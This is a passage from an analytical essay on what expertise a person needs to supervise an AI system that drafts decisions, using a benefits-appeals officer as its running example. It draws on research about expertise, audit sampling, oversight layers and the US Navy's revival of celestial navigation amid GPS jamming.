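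Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence a layperson has of expertise. A layperson cannot predict an eclipse, but on the day she can see whether the astronomer was right, and repeated successes show that the astronomer knows something she does not. Jurors, Goldman notes, have no opportunity to look up the past results of the experts who testify. The officer is better off, because the agency can keep every draft and run the machine on old cases. But nobody can directly observe whether the man should have won his appeal, so a track record on appeals consists of what a panel or a higher tribunal thought of past decisions, and those people need first-order expertise. Track records are often easier to check in medicine, because the course of an illness may show whether the diagnosis was right.

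Goldman calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed", though he rejects outright scepticism about what laypeople can know of experts.

### Experimenting on the machine

Goldman's layperson can only listen to her experts, but the officer can test the machine by re-running a case with an irrelevant fact changed, such as the claimant's name or the order of the documents. If the result changes from rejection to approval, she knows that at least one of the two drafts is wrong, though not which. To see this, she only needs to know that a name has no bearing on how far someone can walk. The test cannot catch consistent errors, such as giving too little weight to every doctor's letter.

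She can also ask what would have changed the result. Suppose the answer is that the machine would have allowed the appeal given evidence of weekly falls. She can then check whether the wife's diary records them. She can also add weekly falls to a copy of the file and run it again. If the machine still rejects the appeal, its explanation was false. This partly answers the objection that a machine's account of itself is weak evidence, because she is testing the account instead of trusting it. An officer with interactional expertise would probably think of better questions, but anyone can carry out the test.

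### What an audit sample can find

The officer can estimate how often the machine is wrong by having a random sample of its drafts checked thoroughly. If 3% of drafts are wrong, the probability that all *n* drafts in a sample are correct is 0.97ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one error is 1 − 0.97ⁿ, which passes 95% at 99 drafts, or about a tenth of her month's appeals.

The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every error in the sample. If she recognises only half, she has a 1.5% chance of finding an error in each draft and needs to check 199 drafts. If she recognises one in ten, she needs to check 998. If she recognises none, no sample is large enough. Sampling reduces the number of cases that need checking, but the errors must still be recognised by someone or something, such as the officer, a panel, a tribunal or a check against a calendar.

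A weak auditor also overestimates the machine's accuracy. Suppose she checks 99 drafts and finds no errors. If she recognises every error, she can be 95% confident that the machine's error rate is below 3%. If she recognises only half, she can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 6%, and she may not know what share of errors she misses.

The less skilled audit can still take less time. Deciding 99 appeals from scratch takes 198 hours, more than the officer works in a month. If a half-hour check catches half the errors, the officer needs to check 199 drafts, which takes about 100 hours. But this works only if the quick check catches some errors of every kind. If it catches every missing letter but always misses a letter given too little weight, even a very large sample will reveal nothing about errors of weight.

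She can also use audits to compare groups. She needs each town's error rate rather than its rejection rate, because one town may have more rejections simply because it has more weak claims. Comparing error rates takes far more than 99 drafts. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one town's error rate is 6% and another's 3%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, she would need to audit roughly 750 drafts from each. A single officer could not audit that many, but an agency could pool the audits of several.

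The officer can also use audits to decide when to stop the machine, if she chooses the threshold in advance. At an error rate of 3%, only about one in a hundred samples of 99 drafts would contain eight or more errors. If the rate rose to 10%, nearly four in five would. A rule of stopping at eight errors would therefore seldom interrupt a machine that was working as usual. It would also spare the officer from arguing with her managers about whether the backlog can wait.

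None of this helps the claimants outside the sample. A sample of 99 contains about three of the month's 30 wrong drafts, and the other 27 go out unless something else catches them. For individual cases, the officer depends on escalating doubtful drafts to the panel. If the panel spends 100 hours a month on them for each officer, as in the earlier example, eight officers need five full-time panel members. Deciding all 8,000 of their appeals by hand would take 100 people.

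### Learning to orchestrate

Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, argue that people who direct AI systems are developing a new kind of expertise, which they call orchestration expertise. It consists of guiding, assessing and answering for work that one may be unable to do oneself. They base their account on Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's model, in which learners start by following explicit rules and, through long practice, come to see directly what a situation calls for. AI lets people produce expert-looking work without that practice, so Rousse and Scapini ask what skill such people need instead.

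They describe three stages. In awakening, a practitioner realises that her expertise no longer covers her work. In calibration, she learns by practice when to rely on the machine. In reimagination, she or her organisation asks whether the job itself should change. Their organisational example is IKEA, which introduced an AI assistant for routine customer inquiries and retrained about 8,500 call-centre workers as interior-design advisers.

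Their main case is an accountant at a restaurant chain, whom they call Maya. Her managers gave her three months to build a live revenue analysis in Power BI, data software she had never used. At first she pasted in code from ChatGPT, and nothing worked. Then she began asking ChatGPT to explain the steps and checking each result against her own spreadsheets and the company's accounting system. She once caught it returning figures for a whole fiscal year when she had asked for particular days. When ChatGPT kept repeating the same answers, a financial controller she had met through a WhatsApp group showed her how he had structured his data.

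Maya supervises code that she could not have written, as the supervisory view says a person can. But she had fifteen years' experience in restaurant accounting and could independently check every figure against the company's books. Her counterpart in the appeals office would be an experienced officer who cannot program the drafting machine, not a newcomer who has never decided an appeal. This is also a single case, from a consulting engagement that one of the two led, and nobody counted the errors she missed.

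Rousse and Scapini acknowledge that the three stages describe people who already know their field to some degree. For newcomers, they propose an apprenticeship under human mentors that includes AI from the start. A novice accountant would not have to do every reconciliation by hand, but would need "enough first-order training" to sense when a confident answer is wrong. This requires more than supervisory competence alone, though not the ability to do the whole job unaided.

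They warn that orchestration expertise is "institutionally fragile", because the systems that make it necessary may also eliminate the junior jobs where people learn the judgement it requires. They cite studies that found employers hiring fewer juniors for work exposed to AI, but note that researchers still dispute the cause. Their remedies include protected posts for novices with limited but consequential assignments, routine human review, and a shared library of AI failures. An agency that adopted supervision to save money on training would probably not pay for these.

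Their account of responsibility gives the supervisory view stronger support. They argue that delivering a piece of work means promising to stand behind it, which includes listening to complaints, fixing what fails and making amends. An officer could keep most of that promise without being able to decide the appeal herself. She could hear the man's complaint, find that the draft had ignored his wife's diary, reopen the file and send it to the panel. But if he asked why the doctor's letter had counted for so little, she could only repeat the machine's reasons or pass on the panel's.

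### Whether anyone can certify it

A law degree or a medical licence is evidence that its holder can do the work, and critics object that nothing comparable exists for supervision. If nobody can test for supervisory competence, an agency could call anyone competent.

*Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, September 2026) gives this objection some support. It reviews 24 publications, most of which present tests or questionnaires about AI use. It finds no validated test of individuals that covers all the abilities needed to supervise AI agents, though some tests cover some of them. These abilities include granting an agent no more access than the task requires, noticing when new evidence has made its plan obsolete, keeping review separate from the original work, and demanding proof that checks were run instead of accepting the agent's report.

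Self-ratings are no substitute for testing people's knowledge of AI. Across three studies, Verí found a pooled correlation of only 0.055 between people's ratings of their own AI knowledge and their test scores, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The exact value is uncertain because all three studies came from one research programme and the largest reports slightly inconsistent figures.

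The review shows a gap in existing tests, which doesn't mean the skill is untestable. Verí searched selectively and was the only person to rate the tests. An officer who reads drafts rarely needs several of the abilities, such as keeping parallel agents from interfering with one another. Some of the partial tests are promising. People who scored higher on a 13-item questionnaire about critical thinking in AI use were also more accurate at judging claims in a fact-checking task with a GPT model. In a US Navy robotics course, a realistic scenario revealed more about applied skill than generic tests did. Verí proposes combining tests of knowledge, verification, reliance and realistic performance so that a high score on one cannot make up for failing another, but nobody has yet tried the combination.

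An appeals agency could build a narrower test by hiding 20 wrong drafts among several hundred sound ones and requiring officers to find at least 14. An officer who spots half of all errors would pass about 6% of the time, and one who spots four in five would pass about 91% of the time. The agency would also have to count the sound drafts each officer flagged, since an officer who flagged everything would find all 20. This test is closer to the job than an exam in deciding appeals, because someone who decides a single case well may still miss an error in the four-hundredth draft of the month.

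People who can do the work themselves would have to write or select the flawed drafts used to test officers. The errors in those drafts would also need to resemble the ones the machine makes. Those may change whenever the supplier updates it, so officers would have to take a new test after each major update.

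## Positions between the two

Somebody has to keep first-order expertise even if the officer never uses it, if only to write the flawed drafts that test her. The middle positions share this premise but differ on who should keep it. One is that the officer needs enough fluency to question the people who have the skill. Another is that she needs none, as long as the agency employs such people and she can reach them. A third is that her job is to judge what the decision is for and whom it affects, while others do the technical work.

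### Enough to question

In 1972 Harry Collins, a British sociologist, began interviewing physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he spent more time with them than with other sociologists and went to nearly all their conferences. In *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (2016), Collins reports that he could not do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help build a detector, but he could discuss the physics over dinner and, he thought, make reasonable technical judgements. He named this ability interactional expertise. He calls the expertise of someone who can also do the work contributory expertise, which is close to first-order expertise. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006) describes interactional expertise as the medium of communication in peer review, review committees and interdisciplinary projects.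 If that is right, people already make important judgements about work they could not do themselves.

Collins tested himself with a version of a parlour game in which a judge questions hidden players who pretend to be someone else. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, and Collins and another physicist from the field answered them by email. Nine other physicists from the field read both sets of answers, without names, and tried to identify Collins's. Seven could not tell, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

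By 2015 he was going to about one meeting a year and suspected that his knowledge had faded, so he ran a larger test. A Cardiff physicist wrote eight new questions, one of them about the kinds of noise a detector escapes by being underground. Collins answered them, and so did three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his research. Markers gave each answer between one and four points, for a maximum of 32. The average totals depended heavily on who was marking:

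| Who answered | Marks from four gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from two other social scientists | Marks from Collins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists who knew his research | 17 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 | 28 |

The physicists put Collins within two points of the specialists and well above everyone else. The marks he gave bear more directly on supervision, because a marker, like the officer reviewing a draft, judges somebody else's answer. Collins placed the specialists ten points above the astronomers, although he could not have done the specialists' work. The two social scientists without his fluency gave every group between 17 and 20 points, so they could hardly tell an expert from an outsider. However, the groups were tiny, and Collins gave his own answers three points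 more than the physicists did.

*Spot the physicist*, a Physics World review of the book in which Collins and his colleague Robert Evans set out the theory, objects to the game's ban on mathematical questions. Collins and Evans had argued that physicists do not use mathematics when they referee papers or judge grant proposals, but an experimental gravitational-wave physicist told the reviewer that mathematics was central to his work. The reviewer would also rather have a paper on gravitational waves refereed by a physicist from another field than by a fluent sociologist, and complains that the theory generalises from a single case study.

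The 2015 test only weakly supports the reviewer's preferred referee. Collins asked two physicists from a university where few people worked on gravitational waves to mark the same answers. One gave nearly random marks. The other picked out the specialists but ranked Collins with the outsiders. The eight questions asked for explanations, whereas a referee may also have to find the mistake in a calculation.

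In the appeals office, this position would require the officer to follow an argument about the man's falls and ask what a specialist would ask. For example, she might ask whether the doctor saw him fall or wrote down what he told her, and whether the assessor watched him walk 200 metres or only asked if he could. The agency could test the officer much as Collins tested himself. It would send the same questions about a file to her and to a member of the panel that decides escalated appeals, then ask other members to tell the answers apart. To pass, she would probably need to spend a long time among people who decide appeals, but she would not have to decide any herself.

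### Fluency without practitioners

Collins thinks that anyone who stops mixing with practitioners will lose interactional expertise, and he offers himself as an example. He was sure that the physicists had all got the question about building underground wrong. He thought the main reason to build underground was to escape small changes in gravity caused by wind changing the density of the air. That had been correct ten years earlier, but physicists had since found that the effect was small and that ripples in the ground were a more serious problem.

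Collins had also lost his sense of whom to believe, and he felt this loss more. When an apparent detection set off a flood of emails in September 2015, he saved messages from 45 people and roughly knew only 20 of them. A few years earlier, he estimates, he would have known about 40. Knowledge of whom to believe rarely appears in print. In 1996 Joe Weber, whose claims to have detected gravitational waves had started a controversy in the 1970s, published a paper with new evidence. Collins asked around and found that nobody else had read it, because Weber's credibility had fallen so low. In 2015 the same paper still passed the automated screening of a physics preprint server.

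This is a problem for an agency that plans to employ fluent supervisors and let the practitioners go. Collins argues that a person can learn what it is to play tennis by talking to players, but that there must be people who play. A newcomer to the appeals office could pick up the vocabulary by reading old decisions or talking to the drafting machine, which may well have learned from thousands of those decisions. But she might not learn which doctors' letters the panel has come to discount, and she would be using ideas she got from the machine to question it.

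The ratio of supervisors to practitioners matters too. Collins was one outsider in a large community of practicing physicists. In the earlier example, eight officers rely on five panel members, and in a larger system the supervisors could outnumber the practitioners many times over. His tests do not show whether fluency survives in a group where most conversations are between people who cannot do the work.

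### Expertise held by the institution

If the panel has to exist anyway, perhaps the officer does not even need fluency. A hospital does not expect every doctor to be able to read every scan if a radiologist is on call. On this view, the agency must have first-order expertise, but each decider needs only to know when to use it.

*Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) explains why organisations have ordinary workers learn to solve the common or easy problems and specialists deal with the exceptional or hard ones. They do this because it is hard to find the person who can solve a given problem. Suppose an officer in an appeals office without a machine works 160 hours a month and spends two hours on each case, so she opens 80 cases. If she passes one in ten to a senior colleague who also takes two hours a case, the senior spends 16 hours a month on them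 and can serve ten officers. If the agency trains its officers to handle half of those harder cases too, one senior can serve twenty. The agency has to compare the cost of the extra training with the cost of the seniors it no longer needs.

In *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg survey later research and find that the small empirical literature has so far confirmed many of the theory's more prominent implications. But in these hierarchies, people higher up can solve the problems that those below them cannot, whereas the officer supervises a machine that knows more than she does on most appeals.

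The usual way of passing problems up also fails. In an ordinary office, a person passes a case up when she realises that she cannot solve it. The machine produces a draft whether or not it can solve the case, so the 30 wrong drafts are not passed up unless the officer doubts them or the machine attaches a warning. If the machine attached warnings to the 50 drafts that the officer escalated in the earlier example, the agency could send those drafts straight to the panel, and she would add nothing to accuracy.

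*Keeping an Eye on AI* shares the work out by task instead of by difficulty and proposes at least three layers:

- Real-time overseers watch individual outputs and can change or stop them before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient.
- Systemic overseers look for patterns across many cases, such as a gradual loss of accuracy, and have the system redesigned or retrained.
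- Compliance overseers enforce laws and contracts. A hospital's compliance officer might use patient reports to require retraining.

A person in one layer who detects a risk she cannot deal with can report it to someone in another. In the paper's hospital example, the radiologist overrides a wrong output, a governance committee restricts the system to certain groups of patients, and the clinical lead suspends it for the conditions where it fails. Such an arrangement would help the appeals officer, because somebody with 8,000 drafts could tell that the machine had begun to give less weight to diaries kept by relatives, which she could not tell from ten minutes with one file.

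However, neither of the other layers decides the man's appeal. A systemic overseer can have the machine corrected for the next claimant, and a compliance officer can insist on it, but the man still needs someone to weigh his doctor's letter. The hospital example does not show that a real-time overseer can do without the skill to weigh evidence, because the overseer there is a radiologist, who can read the scan. Extra layers also carry a risk. When the researchers used their template to describe oversight in hiring, they found that two designated overseers might each leave responsibility to the other.

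### Where escalation ends

Suppose the officer doubts a draft decision on an appeal and sends it to her manager. He cannot judge it either, so he sends it to head office, where another supervisor asks a second machine. Everyone has followed the rule to pass doubtful cases up, but nobody has judged the appeal. Unless the case reaches a person who can judge it or an independent check that can settle it, the last person in the chain signs without knowing any more than the officer did.

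An agency can also stop the regress with a rule, such as granting every appeal still in doubt, so that nobody needs the skill. But if the 50 doubtful drafts are all refusals and 35 of them are right, the rule corrects 15 decisions and makes 35 right ones wrong, so the month's total of correct decisions falls from 970 to 950. A legislature might still choose the rule if it thinks that refusing a disabled man his money is much worse than paying someone who does not qualify.

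Otherwise the agency needs its panel, which may be cheaper than keeping every officer in practice. Eight officers who each decide appeals by hand for 40 hours a month use the time of two full-time staff. A panel of five whose members stay for 20 years needs one new member every four years. If training takes two years, the agency pays for half a post on average. Trainees need ordinary appeals to learn from, though, and the machine now drafts the decisions on those, so the agency has to set some appeals aside for them.

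This position would ask the officer to doubt the right drafts and to know who can decide them. Its main weakness is that doubting the right drafts may take much of the skill she is supposed not to need. It also makes her authority depend on the panel's capacity. The five members have time for only 50 drafts a month from each of the eight officers. If each officer starts to doubt 100, half of those will have to wait or go out without the panel's review, and an officer whose doubts change nothing will probably come to doubt fewer drafts.

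### Authority over ends

Medical knowledge cannot settle whether a wrongful refusal is worse than a wrongful payment. Some people would reserve questions like this, about what a decision should achieve, for humans. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano proposes this kind of division of labour for whole democracies in *Rational deliberation among experts and citizens* (2012), a chapter of *Deliberative Systems*. He holds that citizens should choose a society's basic aims, meaning the things they value for their own sake and the trade-offs between them, and that legislators, officials and experts should work out how to achieve those aims. On this view, economists would estimate whether a higher minimum wage increases unemployment, and by how much, while citizens would decide how much unemployment to accept in return for better pay.

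Christiano thinks people come to understand their values and interests in everyday life, whereas making policy is a full-time job and citizens already have jobs. He also thinks a person's background and interests shape their choice of aims more than they shape scientific theories. People therefore have more reason to want an equal vote on aims than on theories.

His decision-makers need to understand surprisingly little of the expert knowledge they use. The experts rule out theories that have no substantial support among them, and a politician may act on any of the others, even without a good reason to prefer it. This makes sense, he argues, only under conditions that keep the experts reliable:

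- Parties and interest groups bring experts together with laypeople who share their aims and can therefore trust them.
- People whose knowledge partly overlaps pass explanations along, from the economist to the policy analyst, then to the politician and the voter.
- Rival experts have a motive to expose one another's mistakes.
- Experts who are caught out lose their reputation or their influence.

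Christiano claims only that a democracy can work like this, and he admits that the evidence is incomplete.

An appeals agency that buys one drafting machine from one supplier lacks competing suppliers, but it can still provide the overlapping knowledge. An officer with interactional expertise would supply some of that overlap, because she could follow the panel's reasons and explain them to the claimant.

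Prijić-Samaržija (2015), in *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy*, broadly agrees with Christiano and sets out the usual objections to giving experts a privileged say. One is that knowing more about politics does not entitle anyone to decide for other people what is good for them. Another is that experts have interests and perspectives of their own. The first objection supports reserving questions about ends for citizens or their representatives. The second is harder to reconcile with the division of labour, since experts choosing the means may let their own interests influence the choice.

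Lay jurors are the most familiar example of people who hold a reserved role without technical skill. In a poisoning trial, they hear from toxicologists, whose tests none of them could run, and then decide whether the evidence leaves a reasonable doubt. But they are an awkward example of authority over ends, because Parliament and the judge have already settled what the law is for, and a large part of the jurors' work is deciding what happened. They also do all of that work themselves, and nobody gives them a drafted verdict to approve. Jurors therefore show that ordinary people can weigh expert evidence and reach a decision that others accept, but not that ordinary people could supervise a machine that had reached a verdict first. The citizens' juries that Christiano mentions, where experts explain the background and ordinary citizens discuss which policy to adopt, fit his division better.

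If the appeals officer's authority rested on ends, she would have to know what the benefit is for and understand the man who is claiming it. Suppose the rule refuses the benefit to anyone who can walk 200 metres. The man usually manages the distance but falls about once a week, and the officer learns by talking to him that he no longer goes out without his wife. Whether he "can" walk 200 metres depends partly on what the benefit is meant to make possible. An officer who could not assess the medical evidence might still see that the draft had applied a narrower test than the law requires. She would need time for these conversations. Spending half an hour with each of 1,000 claimants a month would take 500 hours, but seeing only the 50 whose drafts she doubts would take 25.

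### When choosing the means settles the end

Sentencing is a harder test for this position. A judge sentencing a burglar may want to punish him, protect the public and help him stop offending. If she asks a machine for the sentence that best serves those aims, she has to tell it how much each one counts. She may not know that until she sees what the options would do in his case. If he went to prison for two years, he would lose his job and his flat, while a community order might leave his victims feeling that the court had done nothing.

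The length of a prison sentence is itself the punishment, not merely a means to it, so a judge who chooses two years instead of three has decided how much the offender deserves. A machine can tell her what other courts did in similar cases, how often people with his record reoffend, and whether the local prison has a place on a drug programme. But Christiano counts the trade-offs between values among the aims, and in sentencing the trade-off is different in every case. If the judge makes all of those trade-offs herself, little of the decision is left to delegate. Competence in values is then no longer an easier requirement than first-order expertise, because it makes up most of what a sentencing judge needs to be good at.

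That does not mean only professionals can have it. In many German criminal trials, lay judges sit beside professional judges and vote with them on both guilt and the sentence. A lawyer in the room tells them what the law allows, and they hear the case before anyone has settled on an answer.

The man's appeal contains a smaller version of the same difficulty. Deciding how much to believe his wife's diary means judging the evidence, but also judging how far the state should trust the people who ask it for help. If the machine's designers have already fixed how much weight a relative's diary gets, they have made part of the decision that this position reserves for the officer, possibly without her ever knowing.

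## Celestial navigation and other obsolete skills as analogies

Appeals officers may be able to lose the ability to weigh a doctor's letter without much harm. Those who think so can cite navigation by the stars, which satellites made unnecessary for most voyages. Their opponents can cite it too, because the US Navy stopped teaching it and later resumed.

A celestial navigator uses a sextant to measure the angle between the horizon and the sun or a star. With the exact time and an almanac that lists the positions of the sun and stars, she can turn that angle into a line on the chart, somewhere along which the ship lies. A second measurement gives a second line, and the ship is where the two cross. In good conditions she can fix the position to within a mile or two, while a satellite receiver can fix it to within metres, at any hour and in cloud.

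### How the US Navy dropped the skill and took it back

The US Naval Academy ended its course in celestial navigation in 1998, according to *U.S. Navy Midshipmen Returning to the Sextant* (Laursen, 2015). The Navy's own account, *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), gives the date as 2006, the year the Navy ended the training in the fleet. The Navy had already dropped the subject from its officer training at civilian universities in 2000.

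The U.S. Navy stopped teaching its officers celestial navigation to save time. Rear Admiral Michael White, the head of Navy training, says in KPBS's *U.S. Navy Brings Back Navigation By The Stars For Officers* that young officers had to learn a complex electronic chart system, which combines GPS with radar and other sensors, and that the Navy does not have "infinite training time".

Celestial navigation training returned for officers in 2011 and at the Academy in the summer of 2015. The Navy worried that an enemy could shoot down the satellites or, more probably, jam or hack their signals. Lieutenant Commander Ryan Rogers of the Academy complained to a local newspaper that "there's no backup". White adds that the Navy wanted its officers to understand the fundamentals. Electronic navigation had also become easier to use and quicker to teach, which freed some of the hours that the old skill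 needed. An appeals agency could likewise use part of the time its machine saves for practice, although the managers in Gan and Gan's model would choose not to.

At first the Naval Academy brought back only three hours of teaching within an existing course, with slides, homework and tests, though nearly 600 midshipmen a year also saw the method used on summer cruises. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching the subject and, as Laursen reports, helped to rebuild the course, which is partly why the Navy could recover from its mistake. If every benefits agency in a country bought the same drafting machine and stopped practising in the same few years, none of them could help the others start again.

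The Navy has since gone further. In July 2026 DVIDS, the US military's media service, reported that the course for ships' navigators had grown from five weeks to seven since 2025. The commander of surface forces had also ordered all ships to practise celestial navigation on open-ocean crossings.

### Jamming, spoofing and the review of seafarers' training

Jamming drowns out a satellite's weak signal with noise, so the receiver can't determine its position. Spoofing replaces the real signal with a counterfeit, so the receiver shows a wrong position that looks normal to the crew, as Kassas explains in *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals*. The two often occur together. Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind* describes receivers that lose the real satellites to jamming, search for similar signals, and lock on to the stronger fake.

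Both are now common. The maritime intelligence company Windward counted an average of 5,131 jamming incidents a day worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, according to the shipping news agency PortNews. The incidents affected 124,235 different ships, 11.7% more than in the previous quarter. A witness told a British parliamentary hearing that jamming hit 970 ships a day in the Strait of Hormuz in June 2026, according to The National.

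Interference rarely leads to a publicly known accident. The Royal Institute of Navigation estimated that interference affected hundreds of vessels a day in 2025. Its director, Ramsey Faragher, attributes two groundings and one collision that year to interference, at a total cost of close to $100 million. This count leaves out near misses. Many of the affected ships were probably in open water, where an error of a few miles does no harm, or had someone on the bridge using radar and looking out of the window.

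On 1 October 2026 the UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency warned in Guidance Note 719 that satellite positioning is no longer available everywhere, and encouraged the industry to review its fallback arrangements (Yachting Monthly, *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS*, 2026). The agency wants mariners to practise radar, visual and celestial position-fixing as fallbacks, along with dead reckoning, which means estimating a position from speed, heading and elapsed time.

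The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, is revising its worldwide minimum standards for training crews. DNV's *IMO Sub-Committee on Human Element, Training and Watchkeeping (HTW 12)*, a summary by a ship classification society, lists "How much celestial navigation training is still needed today?" among the questions under discussion in February 2026. It also lists whether training in electronic charts is sufficient, and the two subjects compete for the same hours, as they did in the US Navy. The Nautical Institute's *IMO STCW Review* (2026) says that nothing will be final before the summer of 2030, and it expects adoption late that year.

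The same review has considered whether practice has to be on real cases, a question an appeals agency would also face. Most of the support so far is for letting trainee officers replace up to three months of their sea service with simulator training. IMO's *Report to the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) records the argument that time at sea has its own value as a basis for professional judgement, and the opposing argument that a simulator can show a trainee more types of ship and more emergencies than she would otherwise meet. India's delegation objected that there was no robust evidence for the substitution. If an agency gave its officers closed appeals as exercises, there would be the same doubt about whether these could replace real cases.

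### What the training leaves behind

When people say a profession has kept a skill, they may mean only that it is still on the syllabus. *An Exploratory Study to Measure Sextant Technical Skills* (Leclerc and Obeng, 2026) examined what working seafarers retain. The study gave 34 of them, from cadets to captains, a written test on the parts of a sextant and its common calibration errors, then asked them to calibrate one by hand. The participants completed the written test, but none attempted the calibration. This doesn't show that they couldn't do it, but someone who won't calibrate a sextant for a researcher may also be slow to do it at sea when the electronic navigation fails.

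The written scores showed no significant relationship with age, rank, years at sea or how often a person used a sextant. Leclerc and Obeng take this to challenge the assumption that experience and practice preserve skill, but the sample is too small to support that conclusion. With 34 people, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.46 or stronger, a closer relationship than one would expect with rank or age. The tests also measured what people know about a sextant, not whether they can use one to find a ship's position. A British working group that reviewed the syllabus for deck cadets in 2023 recommended in *Deck* that courses keep sextant observations but stop teaching the names of the parts, because nobody needs them to understand the instrument's errors.

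An appeals agency could make the same mistake. It might test its officers on the rules of evidence every year and find that they all pass, although none of them has decided an appeal since it began using the machine.

### Backup, cross-check and understanding

People defend old skills for at least three purposes: as a backup when the machine stops, as a cross-check that exposes false readings, and as a source of understanding. Each purpose requires a different amount of skill.

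A person who serves as a backup must be able to do the whole job well and fast enough to manage without the machine. Celestial navigation meets this standard for a ship in mid-ocean, which needs a position only a few times a day. Arneson points out that electrical faults, worn equipment and satellite malfunctions can also disable GPS, so an attack is not the most likely reason to need the backup.

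In other cases, the old skill restores only a fraction of what the machine did. Major General Paul Tedman, a former head of UK Space Command, told the parliamentary hearing that soldiers with maps and compasses would not keep an army brigade effective, because 3,000 of its systems rely on space. British government research estimated that a week without satellite positioning would cost the maritime sector £1.5 billion, including £1.31 billion in port operations, where a sextant would not help. The appeals office has a similar problem. Working by hand, its eight officers would finish 640 of the month's 8,000 appeals, which is perhaps enough for the urgent ones.

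A cross-check must come from a separate source and be accurate enough to expose a serious error, but it doesn't have to be good enough to replace the machine. A celestial sight accurate to two miles cannot improve on GPS, but it will reveal a spoofed position that is 20 miles out. Walter O'Donnell, who supervises the Navy's navigator course, told DVIDS that students start on charts and other analog methods for this reason. Once they understand what the systems are doing, he said, they can look at a ship's electronic chart, say "that doesn't look right", and start troubleshooting.

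O'Donnell's claim is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The Navy reports that the pass rate for its enlisted navigation specialists rose by 17% after the course grew longer, and that graduates are more confident at sea. Neither result is a measure of how many false positions they notice. Confidence is a poor substitute for that measure, as *Looks Fine to Me* found with people checking code.

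In *Proposed addition of navigational competence to navigate safely* (2023), a submission to the IMO review, the tanker owners' association INTERTANKO warns that an electronic chart may raise no alarm when its position is false, because the system does not detect the error. During navigational audits, its members sometimes saw even well-trained and experienced officers fail to notice that the satellite input was faulty. Those officers presumably knew how to fix a position by other means but did not do so when it mattered, so having the skill does not guarantee using it.

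INTERTANKO proposes a new competence requirement for every officer of the watch. Officers would have to show that they can recognise an unreliable position, know which instruments the interference leaves unaffected, and use those to plot the ship's position. The proposed cross-checks are radar ranges, visual bearings and depth soundings, and do not include the stars. This suggests that the best cross-check near land is often an instrument the navigator uses every day.

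Some cross-checks need no navigational skill. On the night of 29 January 2026, ships approaching Los Angeles and Long Beach broadcast positions that jumped about. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) includes the track of a container ship whose reported speed briefly exceeded 100 knots, which anyone who has seen a container ship knows is impossible. But a careful spoofer would move the position at a believable speed, and that clue would disappear. Similarly, an officer can easily see that a draft has ignored the doctor's letter, but would find it harder to notice that the draft gave the letter slightly too little weight.

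An instrument could also do the cross-check instead of a person. It could work out a ship's position from other radio signals, a method that the electrical engineer Kassas works on. The classification society ClassNK has revised its guidelines to cover ships with equipment that detects jamming and spoofing. But the Maritime and Coastguard Agency expects that many alternatives to satellite positioning will not be available at scale in the near term. An official notice, *MGN 379 (M+F) Amendment 1*, tells watchkeepers to verify positions by other methods, "including non-electronic".

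Checking a GPS position requires a source that doesn't depend on GPS. Ships broadcast their positions to one another through the Automatic Identification System, but each position comes from the ship's own satellite receiver. If a navigator's chart display agrees with the position her ship is broadcasting, that doesn't confirm the position, because both come from GPS.

**Understanding** is the hardest of the three purposes to measure. White compares an officer without the fundamentals to a driver with no sense of north or south who blindly follows the car's navigation system and ends up in the wrong place. In this comparison, understanding is useful because it helps people direct the machine. Others value it for its own sake. Captain Shashi Kumar, a dean at the Merchant Marine Academy, could not imagine calling himself a mariner if he knew nothing about celestial navigation. AVweb's *Modern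 Navigators Are Unerring, But Also Numb To The Universe* describes with regret how far modern navigation has cut people off from the physical world.

Three hours of lessons may be enough to understand how sailors find their position from the stars, but not nearly enough to learn to do it on a moving deck. If an agency only wanted its officers to understand the work, it could have each of them decide perhaps 50 appeals in training and then stop. That might teach them what makes a decision hard, and it would take far less time than 40 hours a month for the rest of their careers, but the understanding might not last.

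### Skills that few people miss

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah draws the opposite lesson from navigation. His essay *The Age of De-Skilling* (2025) points out that sextants displaced an older lore of the stars before satellites displaced sextants, and that people mostly did not regret either loss. Anyone who cites the Navy's return to the sextant as a reason for officers to keep first-order expertise has to explain why nobody insists on the older skill. Pacific islanders once crossed thousands of miles of ocean by the stars without instruments, and their method is a better backup than a sextant because it needs no equipment that could be lost. The Navy revived the sextant partly through an accident of timing, since it was the last of the old skills its older officers had learned.

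Jet airliners went through the same change. They carried sextant ports in the cockpit roof well into the era of radio and inertial navigation, by which time, according to AVweb, the ports were hardly more useful than a vestigial organ.

Calculators are the most familiar case. Few adults can still work out a square root on paper, and it seldom matters, but people do need a sense of roughly how large an answer should be. Someone who multiplies 48 by 52 and sees 249.6 on the screen should notice a misplaced decimal point, because 50 times 50 is 2,500. This cross-check takes far less skill than long multiplication. Schools still teach children arithmetic by hand before they rely on calculators, and the sense of size may well come from having done the sums.

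A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions a processor can run. Few programmers read those instructions, and some of Anthropic's engineers had compilers in mind when they compared AI to earlier moves to higher-level languages. The comparison supports delegation only under favourable conditions like those compilers have. The programmer's own code states what the program should do, so she can run the program to check that it does so. Engineers can also put the same code through two compilers and compare the results. And some people, including those who write compilers, can still read machine code. A benefits rule that depends on whether a man "can" walk 200 metres does not specify the outcome of his case the way source code specifies a program's behaviour.

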